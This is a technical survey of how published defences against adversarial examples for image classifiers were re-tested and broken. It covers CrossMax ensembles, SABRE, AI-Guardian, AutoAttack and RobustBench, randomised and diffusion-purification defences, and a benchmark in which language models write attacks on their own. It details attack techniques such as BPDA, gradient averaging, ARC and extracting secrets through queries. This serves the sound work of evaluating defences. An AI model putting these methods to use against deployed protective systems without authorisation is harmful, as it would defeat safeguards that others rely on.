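*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise, and feeds them to one network. Extra classifiers make predictions from the network's intermediate layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores. The final score for a class is its third-highest value across the layers, so misleading scores from one or two layers cannot decide the outcome.

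The results looked unusually believable. Under a standard suite of attacks, the released code for the defence kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, without adversarial training. These figures were high but not impossible. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain grey image and followed the gradient towards a class, a recognisable picture of that class appeared. They described such human-interpretable attacks as a side effect of robustness.

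Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first tested the original attack rather than the defence. They rebuilt the model's last layer so that every test image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack code found one in only 60% of cases. A plot of the loss also had sharp spikes, mostly from the random noise.

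Their own attack added known techniques one at a time. Its main technique was to search for adversarial examples with a plain average in place of CrossMax, then test them on the real defence.

| Attack at a limit of 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard suite, as in the original test | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
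| CrossMax replaced during the search | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Each figure comes from 100 test images and varied by two to four points between runs. Using the stronger of this attack and a second one on each image gave final figures of 10.9% and 13.6%. The model has some robustness, but far less than one would expect from its gradients. Many robust models have interpretable gradients, but Zhang and colleagues stress that a model with interpretable gradients need not be robust. ME-Net was already a counterexample in 2020.

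Their first version of the re-test, from November 2024, wrongly reported accuracy close to zero. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8-level limit from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the change reached 8 levels after the first round, about 16 after the second, 24 after the third and 31 after the fourth, and could reach 160 after the last. Zhang and Tramèr confirmed the mistake within days, and the table above comes from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished adversarial examples and checking them with a separate script that contains none of the attack code.

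Fort maintained that the defence has real robustness and reported a preliminary result of over 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger version. He also objected to how researchers count successful attacks. At a lecture, he showed the audience altered pictures of a house and the sea and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. Most answered "road" and "mountain", as the model had. If a change of 8 levels can alter what people see, the model's new answer is arguably not an error. This is a fair challenge to the perturbation set, but two pictures and a short list of answers are weak evidence of how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their successful changes were interpretable and others were not.

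Zhang and colleagues had hoped to add a new route to robustness to the three that have lasted: adversarial training, certified training and randomised smoothing. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training scales poorly to larger models and that robustness to one kind of change does not carry over to others.

### Warning signs that reviewers missed

SABRE, a defence by Diallo and Patras that filters noise out of the input, appeared in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. The paper reported figures that a correct test could not have produced. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.6% without an attack to 95.7% under the PGD attack. On images, the defence kept about 93% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel value by up to half the full range, enough to turn any picture plain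 grey.

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that the test code for Diallo and Patras's defence had applied BPDA to a filter that was already differentiable, which replaced a useful gradient with a poor approximation. Diallo and Patras accepted that removing BPDA, a one-line change, reduced accuracy to 0%. They then changed the defence, and the cycle repeated three times.

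| Version of the code | What defeated the original attack | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unnecessary BPDA | Removed it | 0% |
| Second | A rounding step whose gradient pointed the wrong way | Added BPDA | 0% |
| Third | Rounding to eight levels, which made the gradient zero | Skipped the rounding during the search | 0% |
| Fourth | Unknown; following the gradient raised accuracy to 100% | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% |

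For the second version, Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 model, because the authors had not supplied one.

The same conference had accepted AI-Guardian a year earlier. That defence covers part of each image with a secret pattern and shuffles the class labels by a secret rule. Its paper claimed that attacks would succeed less than 15% of the time even if the attacker could replace the central 90% of the picture. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered all the secrets. For example, Carlini found which pixels the pattern covered by changing one pixel at a time and noting when the output stayed the same, which takes 785 queries for an MNIST image. Robustness fell from the claimed 98% to 8%. The 2019 guide had warned about secrets that an attacker can extract by querying the system and about defences that seem to withstand almost unlimited changes.

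### The same problem in privacy research

Tests of privacy defences have overstated protection in a similar way. A membership inference attack tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-tested five defences on CIFAR-10. Because one of them, HAMP, scrambles the confidence scores that the usual attack reads, the researchers used only the predicted labels and identified almost three times as many members. They also measured leakage for the most exposed records instead of the average one. Against an undefended model, an attack that wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members identified 4% of members overall, but the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. On records chosen to resemble the most vulnerable ones, the five defences leaked between 2 and more than 50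 times as much as average-case tests indicated. A standard method that adds noise during training protected these records better at similar accuracy, even with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found the same pattern for attacks that reconstruct faces from the training data. For one defence, changing only the attack's loss and step size raised the share of recognisable reconstructions from 10.5% to 69.2%.

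### Who gains from a strong test

A strong test mostly benefits people other than the defence's authors. If it breaks the defence before submission, they lose the result they hoped to publish, whereas a weaker attack might have left them with a paper. In the SABRE re-test, Carlini suggested that reviewers add to the problem because they are more tempted to accept a paper claiming near-perfect robustness than one claiming a marginal improvement. In an earlier essay, *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?* (2020), Carlini argued that practically any paper claiming strong results under every threat model is wrong, and asked for careful incremental work instead.

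Few outsiders re-tested published defences. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper that did so for every ten that proposed defences. Part of the reason was the labour involved, as those who re-tested the ICLR 2018 defences had spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Re-testing had become easier by 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues could get the source code for all thirteen defences they tested, either publicly or on request.

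Most authors accepted evidence that their defences failed. Tramèr and colleagues contacted all thirteen teams before publishing and offered them code or adversarial examples. The twelve teams that replied all confirmed that the attacks worked. The AI-Guardian team also confirmed that the attack on its defence worked.

Diallo and Patras conceded the first break of SABRE but disputed much of the criticism. They had used "adaptive attack" to mean picking the most effective of several existing attacks for each image, and they considered designing a new attack outside the scope of their paper. They also held that their threat model covered only attackers who use gradients, which excluded random noise and gradient-free attacks. Carlini replied that an attacker who can compute a gradient can also ignore it. He also sent them adversarial examples for the fourth version, which they declined to check.

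Researchers who re-test defences also have an incentive to report larger failures, since a drop to zero makes a more striking paper than a drop to 14%. The faulty attack on the 2024 ensemble overstated the drop, and Fort, an author of the defence, found the bug by trying to reproduce the result.

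## Standard attack suites and automated attackers, 2020–2026

Authors who test their own defence have to choose the attacks and settings, and many overstated results came from poor choices. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried to remove these choices by introducing AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that runs with the same settings on every model. They had found that even authors who tried to follow the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues could produce poor evaluations, and they blamed the lack of a test that works without adjustment for each new defence.

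### The four attacks in AutoAttack

PGD's user has to choose a step size, and a bad choice can make a weak model look robust. Auto-PGD (APGD) sets the step size automatically. It starts with steps twice as large as the permitted change, so 16 levels when the limit is 8, and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. This lets it explore the perturbation set with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

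AutoAttack runs APGD with two losses. One is cross-entropy, the usual choice, whose gradient can vanish when a network's logits are very large, as happened with defensive distillation. The other is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 2 and 1, the loss is −3/4. A network that multiplies all its logits by 100 gets −300/400, the same value, so scaling up the logits can't make the gradient vanish. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

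The other two attacks are FAB and Square Attack. FAB searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, instead of the highest loss within the limit. Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries. Both have few settings, and Croce and Hein found that the same values worked well across models and datasets. The suite counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

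### What the suite found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, most of them from papers at recent leading conferences. For all but one model, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported when they used a version of the suite that required slightly more computation. The gap exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those. For the one exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used 180 restarts of a PGD variant.

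The table shows the accuracy that each attack left on five CIFAR-10 models at a limit of about 8 levels.

| Defence | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
| Control of neural level sets | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
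| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On the second model, APGD with cross-entropy barely lowered accuracy, because the network's large logits made nearly all of the gradient vanish. FAB failed completely on k-winners-take-all, where the gradient-free attack did best. The DLR version of APGD was the most dependable across all the models. Accuracy under it was never more than 12 points higher than under the best single attack, while for each of the other attacks the gap reached at least 59 points on some model.

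Croce and Hein had to modify AutoAttack for randomised defences. They averaged each gradient over 20 draws and left out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a little randomness can undo them. Accuracy under attack was lower than reported in all nine tests, and by more than 10 percentage points in seven. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

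### RobustBench and the defences it excludes

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built around the AutoAttack suite. An earlier website had collected robustness claims and outside re-tests of them, but too few researchers submitted re-tests. RobustBench itself runs AutoAttack on each submitted model and also accepts results from stronger attacks. It lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack, and ranks models by the latter. *VanillaBench* calls it the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

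A single test can be reliable only for defences that it is able to attack, so the leaderboard excludes three kinds:

- **Defences with zero gradients**, such as those that round the colours of an image. Gradient attacks fail on them, gradient-free attacks are weaker, and BPDA requires a substitute function chosen for each case.
- **Randomised defences.** Averaging over random draws often works, but sometimes it is not enough. The noise also makes both white-box and black-box attacks less effective. And because the label for an image can change from one run to the next, robust accuracy no longer has the same meaning.
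- **Defences that run an optimisation at test time**, as Defense-GAN does. Computing a gradient through the whole optimisation is very difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues say that uncertified defences with these features often just make gradient attacks harder. They accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard and promise to relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test. The second rule also excludes randomised smoothing that classifies by random sampling, even though smoothing comes with a proof of robustness. The noisy ensemble of 2024 supports their caution about randomness, because it did far better under a standard suite than under a tailored attack.

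AutoAttack can also overstate the robustness of models that satisfy the rules. On k-winners-take-all, Square Attack pushed accuracy more than 10 points below the level the gradient attacks had reached, which is a known sign of masked gradients. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

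### Defences that fit the suite

The 2019 guide had pointed out that researchers had tuned all existing attacks on existing defences, so there was a good chance that those attacks would do badly on a new one. A fixed suite such as AutoAttack carries the same risk. Because its settings are public, a developer can also test many versions of a defence against it and publish the one with the best score. This favours more robust versions, but also versions that AutoAttack happens to handle badly, and the developer may not know which kind they have published.

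MeanSparse, which appears on RobustBench, is a likely example. Developers add this operation to a network after adversarial training. It removes small variations in the network's internal features around their average, so the gradient there is zero. MeanSparse seemed to improve three leading networks under AutoAttack, but an attack combining APGD with BPDA removed the gain each time. The last row is from the CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

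| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2024 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, 2023 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

AutoAttack's automatic warning flagged none of these results, but it did flag a 2021 defence that added a component based on differential equations to an existing network. That model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adding adversarial examples copied from the original network to the evaluation reduced its accuracy to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%.

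Only five of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard have a best known accuracy more than 0.2 points below their AutoAttack score. This is weak evidence that the other scores are right, because most of those models may never have faced an attack designed for them. Better evidence is that most of the leading entries use adversarial training, which has withstood many tailored attacks. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy in their own test and still has 44.04%.

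As of April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model, from 2024, had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. Its training used 300 million synthetic images. The best CIFAR-100 model had 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% accuracy on clean images.

In a small study reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper behind the CIFAR-10 leader, people classified about 90% of AutoAttack's images correctly. The paper attributes the remaining errors to images that had changed so much that the original label no longer fitted. It estimates that a model trained with the same methods would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training to match people, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The 90% figure supports Fort's objection that some changes of 8 levels alter what people see, so a perfect score on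 this test is probably not a sensible goal.

### Automating the adaptive attack

A fixed suite cannot adapt to a new defence, so the next step was to automate the adaptation. A program could examine each defence and choose a different attack for it, so automation does not require a single strategy that works on every defence. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated in 2020, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the particular defence. RobustBench likewise states that such tests cannot be standardised "by definition".

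Yao, Bielik and colleagues built a program of this kind (*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, 2021). They noticed that experts mostly combine known parts, and sorted these parts into three groups: attack algorithms with their settings, changes to the network that make it easier to attack, and loss functions. The program searches for a good combination in two stages.

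1. It tries applying BPDA to different parts of the network, then tries removing layers, and keeps the version that is easiest to attack. It uses this version only to search for adversarial examples, which it then tests on the real defence.
2. It builds a sequence of attacks, choosing each one for its success on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool. To save time, it tries many candidates on a few images and retests only the best quarter on more images.

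Yao and colleagues tested the program on 24 defences. On ten of them it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the other 14 it did about as well or slightly better. They said the program automates only part of the work, because it can combine known techniques but cannot invent new ones.

Language models can read a defence's code and write new attack code, which makes them a stronger test of the 2020 claim. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the models succeed without human help. Carlini and Tramèr worked on both this study and the 2020 one.

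The model receives the defence's paper and source code, a working version of the classifier, a limit on the size of the changes and 1,000 images. It has to return altered versions of the images within the limit, by any method and with any amount of computation. In the main count, a defence is broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half its accuracy on clean images. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from research papers, and 24 simplified ones from a course that teaches people to attack defences.

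| Attacker | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did about equally well on the simplified defences, but the newer one broke more than twice as many of the real ones. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, describes where attempts failed. Carlini and colleagues split the task into four steps: run the classifier, make it differentiable, carry out a one-step attack and extend it to many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real defences at the time, completed these steps for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 implementations respectively. It failed to get the other 20 running in the required form, so it never got to attack them. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because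 the models kept calling functions that this version did not have. When a defence had obfuscated gradients that pointed in a useless direction, the model never found the right fix.

These results contradict the strong form of the 2020 claim, though less than the 37% figure may suggest. Gradient-free attacks that need no tailoring break some of the defences. Published attacks had already broken others, and the models may have been trained on those papers. However, giving a model the relevant attack paper did not make it much more successful.

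Some defences may be impossible to break by the benchmark's definition. To break the network of Mądry and colleagues, an attack would have to push the network's accuracy below 43.57%, half its clean accuracy of 87.14%, but the best known attack leaves it at 44.04%. The benchmark includes few such defences, but if they cannot be broken, even a perfect attacker would score less than 100%.

There seem to be no published results on the benchmark for models released in 2026. Many of the recorded failures were programming problems, and language models have improved greatly at programming since Claude Opus 4, so current models could probably score well above 37%. *Claudini* (2026), a study of AI agents that design attack algorithms, proposes making automated attack search the minimum standard for evaluating defences.

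### How representative the published breaks are

To assemble the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of papers on the preprint server arXiv for defences that they could run.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Nearly all papers from ten years | 612,495 |
| Possibly about adversarial machine learning, according to a simple text classifier | About 10,000 |
| Possibly about defences, according to GPT-4o | 1,652 |
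| Confirmed defences with public code, each different from the others | 211 |
| Defences that ran after a few hours of work | 46 |

They also count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later studies showed to be ineffective. Thirty is about 2% of the 1,652 candidates and 14% of the 211 confirmed defences, but neither figure is a failure rate. The 1,652 include dozens of close variants of adversarial training and, because the filter was deliberately loose, papers that propose no defence. The 211 exclude defences without public code and may not include all of the thirty. Most importantly, some unbroken defences may never have been attacked. Carlini and colleagues explain that researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so attack papers tend to cover eight to thirteen at once and look for new kinds of failure.

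Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they initially selected, whatever the result, and the 2018 re-test covered every defence at one conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. The thirty defences are therefore not just the easiest targets. They represent prominent new ideas well, but they represent the many papers that make small changes to adversarial training less well.

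Croce and Hein's broader sample included many such papers and showed smaller overstatements. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy by more than 10 points for 13 of the 49 models (27%), and by a few points for most of the others. The true share of large overstatements may be higher, because AutoAttack misses some adversarial examples and some authors did not reply or could not supply a model.

If an untested defence is a variant of adversarial training, its reported accuracy is therefore probably a few points too high. If it relies on a new idea and has no proof, the record is much worse, since nearly every such defence that experts have examined closely has lost most of its claimed robustness. Checking is often difficult, because 165 of the 211 defences with public code did not run after a few hours of work, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions.

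## Randomised defences after 2018

Researchers continued to propose randomised defences after 2018, although RobustBench excludes them. These defences often score too high because noisy gradients weaken the attack and a single trial per image does not measure how often the defence fails on that image.

### Mixup Inference and ME-Net

Mixup Inference was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested in 2020. It makes 15 blends of each input image, each 60% input and 40% another randomly chosen image, and averages the network's logits over them. Blending shrinks an attacker's change of 8 intensity levels per pixel to 4.8, and the developers expected the other images to disrupt what remained.

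In the original evaluation, a CIFAR-10 network without blending kept 42.5% accuracy under attack. With blending, it kept 63.4% against an attack that ignored the defence and about 57% against an adaptive attack that ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations. Averaging several failed attacks rarely produces a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues differentiated through all the blends at every step, so that each step followed an averaged gradient. After 50 steps, accuracy fell to 43.9%, 1.4 points above the undefended network.

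ME-Net randomly discards a large share of an image's pixels and rebuilds the picture from the rest. Its developers attacked it with BPDA and several random restarts. It kept 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 50% when they combined it with adversarial training. But restarting an attack does not make its gradients less noisy. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged each gradient over 40 random masks, accuracy fell to 15% without adversarial training and 32% with it, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

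Much of the remaining 15% accuracy probably came from training rather than from randomness at test time. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the classifier alone, without the masking, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%. Training on masked and reconstructed images had apparently made the network's features slightly more robust.

### Noise that passes the five warning signs

Popovic and colleagues showed the limits of the five warning signs with a defence called parametric noise injection. It adds random noise to a network's weights or activations, and the network learns during adversarial training how much to add. They tested 16 versions on ImageNet pictures. One version, at a limit of 4 levels, raised accuracy under 10-step PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, that version's accuracy was 44.5%, lower than without the noise.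 All 16 versions did worse than the corresponding noise-free network under PGD with averaged gradients.

The noise had weakened the gradients without making them useless, so attacks still ranked in the expected order. Ten steps of PGD left 60.6% accuracy, and a single step left 71.2%. The noise probably weakened the training attack too. The noisy network was 4 points more accurate on clean images than the noise-free one, as one would expect if its adversarial training had been weaker. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the five checks, but warn that even this may not catch every case.

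### The Barrage of Random Transforms

*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combined many individually weak defences into one. Its method, BaRT, applies a random selection of image transformations, such as blurring, cropping, colour changes and JPEG compression, in a random order. Raff and colleagues hoped that no single change to an image could survive so many combinations. They reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work on ImageNet, even after accounting for obfuscated gradients.

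Some of the transformations have no usable gradient, so the original test used BPDA, with small neural networks trained to imitate the transformations. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that these imitations were poor. Each output pixel of an imitation network could depend only on input pixels up to about 11 pixels away, but cropping a 224-pixel-wide image can move its contents much further. The developers had also trained the networks on untransformed images, although during an attack most of the networks receive images already altered by other transformations.

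Raff and colleagues could not release their code, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence with their help. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 16 levels. The defended model classified 88.1% of clean images correctly.

| Gradient used in the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Imitation networks for most transformations | 52.3% |
| Every transformation treated as if it left the image unchanged | 36.5% |
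| Exact gradients where they exist, imitation networks elsewhere | 25.2% |

The simplest approximation beat the trained imitations, and exact gradients beat both.

Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this type that they could. They searched automatically for the settings that gave the highest accuracy under attack. They used only differentiable transformations, so the attacker had exact gradients and any remaining difficulty came from the randomness.

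| Attack on the tuned defence | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Imagenette, 16 levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with averaged gradients | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| PGD with averaged gradients | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

Averaging gradients was not enough on Imagenette because the average was still too noisy. For well-behaved functions, part of the error of a gradient search after T steps shrinks as σ/√T, where σ measures the noise in each gradient. An attacker who halves the noise therefore needs a quarter as many steps to reduce that part to the same level. Neural networks do not meet the conditions of this result, but Sitawarin and colleagues found that attacks with less noisy gradients succeeded more often.

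Among other changes, Sitawarin and colleagues replaced the attack's usual loss. The usual method computes a cross-entropy loss for each random draw and averages the gradients. The gradient of that loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. A draw with p = 0.10 therefore counts 90 times as much as one with p = 0.99, so the averaged gradient comes mostly from draws on which the attack already succeeds. They instead averaged the logits first and then maximised the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, which gives every draw equal weight.

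They also favoured gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, the shortcuts around its layers, because these varied less between draws. Finally, they added momentum, which carries part of each earlier step into the next so that random errors tend to cancel. The new momentum method alone reduced accuracy to 23%. Without any momentum, the other two changes reduced it to 51%. Reaching 6.3% required all three changes.

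Even this attack took more than a thousand steps to level off, so adversarial training of such a defence requires a great deal of computation. Sitawarin and colleagues tried it with a 50-step attack. Accuracy under attack rose to 8.7% on Imagenette and 41.3% on CIFAR-10, still below the 37.1% and 45.3% that ordinary adversarial training achieved in the same tests.

### Randomised ensembles

An attacker can fail even when the averaged gradient has no noise. A randomised ensemble picks one of a few networks at random for each query, so the attacker can calculate the average over them exactly. Pinot and colleagues proposed such a defence in 2020. They trained one network with PGD, trained a second on adversarial examples built against the first, and reported accuracy about 15 points above that of a single adversarially trained network.

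Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that these gains came from evaluating the ensembles with attacks on their average loss. Suppose an ensemble uses two networks equally often. An attacker can fool the first by moving the image 0.8 units to the right, or the second by moving it 0.8 units up, and may move it 1 unit in total. The average gradient points diagonally. A diagonal move of 1 unit goes only 0.71 units right and 0.71 up, so it fools neither network, and the ensemble appears fully robust. A move of 1 unit to the right would have fooled the first network, and therefore the ensemble half the time.

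Their attack, ARC, deals with the networks one at a time:

1. Take the network that the defence uses most often.
2. Estimate the direction to its nearest decision boundary by treating the network as linear around the current image.
3. Add a step in that direction to the perturbation and scale the result back to the permitted size.
4. Keep the step only if it does not raise the ensemble's expected accuracy.
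5. Continue with the next network, and repeat the whole round many times.

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that ARC finds an adversarial example whenever one exists for an ensemble of linear two-class classifiers that all label the original image correctly. PGD on the average loss lacks this guarantee.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Single adversarially trained network | Ensemble, PGD on the average loss | Ensemble, ARC |
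|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Simple arithmetic would have cast doubt on the 61.1%. The defence works best when it uses the first network, shown in the second column, about 90% of the time. Running PGD on that network alone reduces its accuracy to 45.7%. Even if the second network labels every image correctly, the ensemble's expected accuracy is at most 0.9 × 45.7% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 51%.

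A higher average loss did not mean a better attack. Running PGD ten times from random points and keeping the result with the highest average loss left the ensemble 62.95% accurate, compared with 62.80% after a single random start. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied how often the defence used each network, they found that it was most robust under ARC when it always used the first one and never randomised.

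They also tested an ensemble of three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each network correctly labelled about 87% of the examples built against the others. The ensemble's accuracy was 43.4% under PGD on the average loss and 14.9% under ARC.

### When a random mixture can help in principle

According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, Pinot and colleagues showed theoretically that a randomised classifier can be more robust than any deterministic one when the attacker's strategy is deterministic. In 2021, Meunier and colleagues dropped the assumption of a deterministic attacker and gave further reasons to randomise.

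Choosing between classifiers at random helps when they have different weaknesses. Suppose an attacker can turn a picture of a cat into version A or version B, and one classifier mislabels only A while the other mislabels only B. If the defence always uses the same classifier, the attacker can always succeed by choosing the version it mislabels. If the defence instead tosses a coin to choose the classifier after the attacker has committed to a version, the attack succeeds only half the time. If the attacker can also make a version C that both classifiers mislabel, mixing them gives no protection for this picture.

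This comparison is with the individual classifiers in the mixture. Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues proved in 2023 that, with only two classes, some other deterministic classifier always does at least as well as the randomised one. To see why, let h(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier labels x "cat", and consider a fixed rule that answers "cat" whenever h(x) is above a threshold t.

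1. For a picture of a cat, let m be the lowest value of h that the attacker can reach. The randomised classifier is then right with probability m. The fixed rule is right if t is below m.
2. If t is chosen evenly between 0 and 1, it falls below m with probability m. Averaged over all thresholds, the fixed rules do exactly as well on this picture as the randomised classifier.
3. For a picture of a dog, let M be the highest value of h within reach. The randomised classifier is right with probability 1 − M, and so is the average fixed rule.
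4. The same equality therefore holds over a whole set of pictures. The fixed rules cannot all be worse than their own average, so at least one threshold does as well as the randomised classifier or better.

In the example, h is 0.5 for both versions of the cat, so any threshold below 0.5 protects that picture completely. The same threshold may expose pictures of dogs, so the proof has to cover all the pictures together.

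The fixed rule needs the exact value of h, so it must run every network in the ensemble for each query, while the random mixture runs only one. Randomised ensembles can therefore still save computation, which is why Dbouk and Shanbhag consider them worth pursuing.

### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification is the most prominent randomised defence of recent years. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds Gaussian noise to the input to mask the attacker's changes, removes the noise with a diffusion model in many small steps, and classifies the result. Unlike certified smoothing with a diffusion model, DiffPure takes no vote over noisy copies and offers no proof of robustness. Its developers reported accuracy under AutoAttack up to 5.4 points higher than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.7 points higher on ImageNet.

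To attack the whole defence, a tester has to compute a gradient through dozens of runs of a large network, and storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory. Many papers therefore used BPDA and treated purification as if it left the image unchanged. This approximation works well for blurring or JPEG compression. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that diffusion purifiers make much larger structured changes, even to clean images, so the approximation doesn't fit them.

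DiffPure's developers used the adjoint method instead, which saves memory by solving a second equation for the gradient. In theory the gradient is exact, but in practice its quality depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced this method by computing the gradient directly through a shortened process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. They then tested the resulting attack images on the full defence. They averaged over 20 draws and ran PGD for 200 steps. The results are for CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8 levels.

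| Defence | Gradient in the earlier type of test | Accuracy left | Accuracy with direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.9% | 33.5% |

The measured robustness also depended on the attack. With the shortcut gradients, DiffPure's accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under PGD. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) notes that DiffPure's developers had already found that AutoAttack's version for randomised models was sometimes a weaker attack than the standard version. The paper avoids both the adjoint method and the shortcut. It computes exact gradients by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest, which requires extra computation.

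Other re-tests of DiffPure reached almost the same figure as Lee and Kim. *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 70.6% to 46.9%, and *ADBM* (2024) reduced it from 71.3% to 45.8%. Both results are close to the 44.0% that the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues keeps under the best known attack, and far below the 73.7% that the leading adversarially trained network keeps. DiffPure held up better against small ℓ2 changes. With these limited to 0.5, Lee and Kim's attack left it with 79.5% accuracy, about 2 points less than AutoAttack did.

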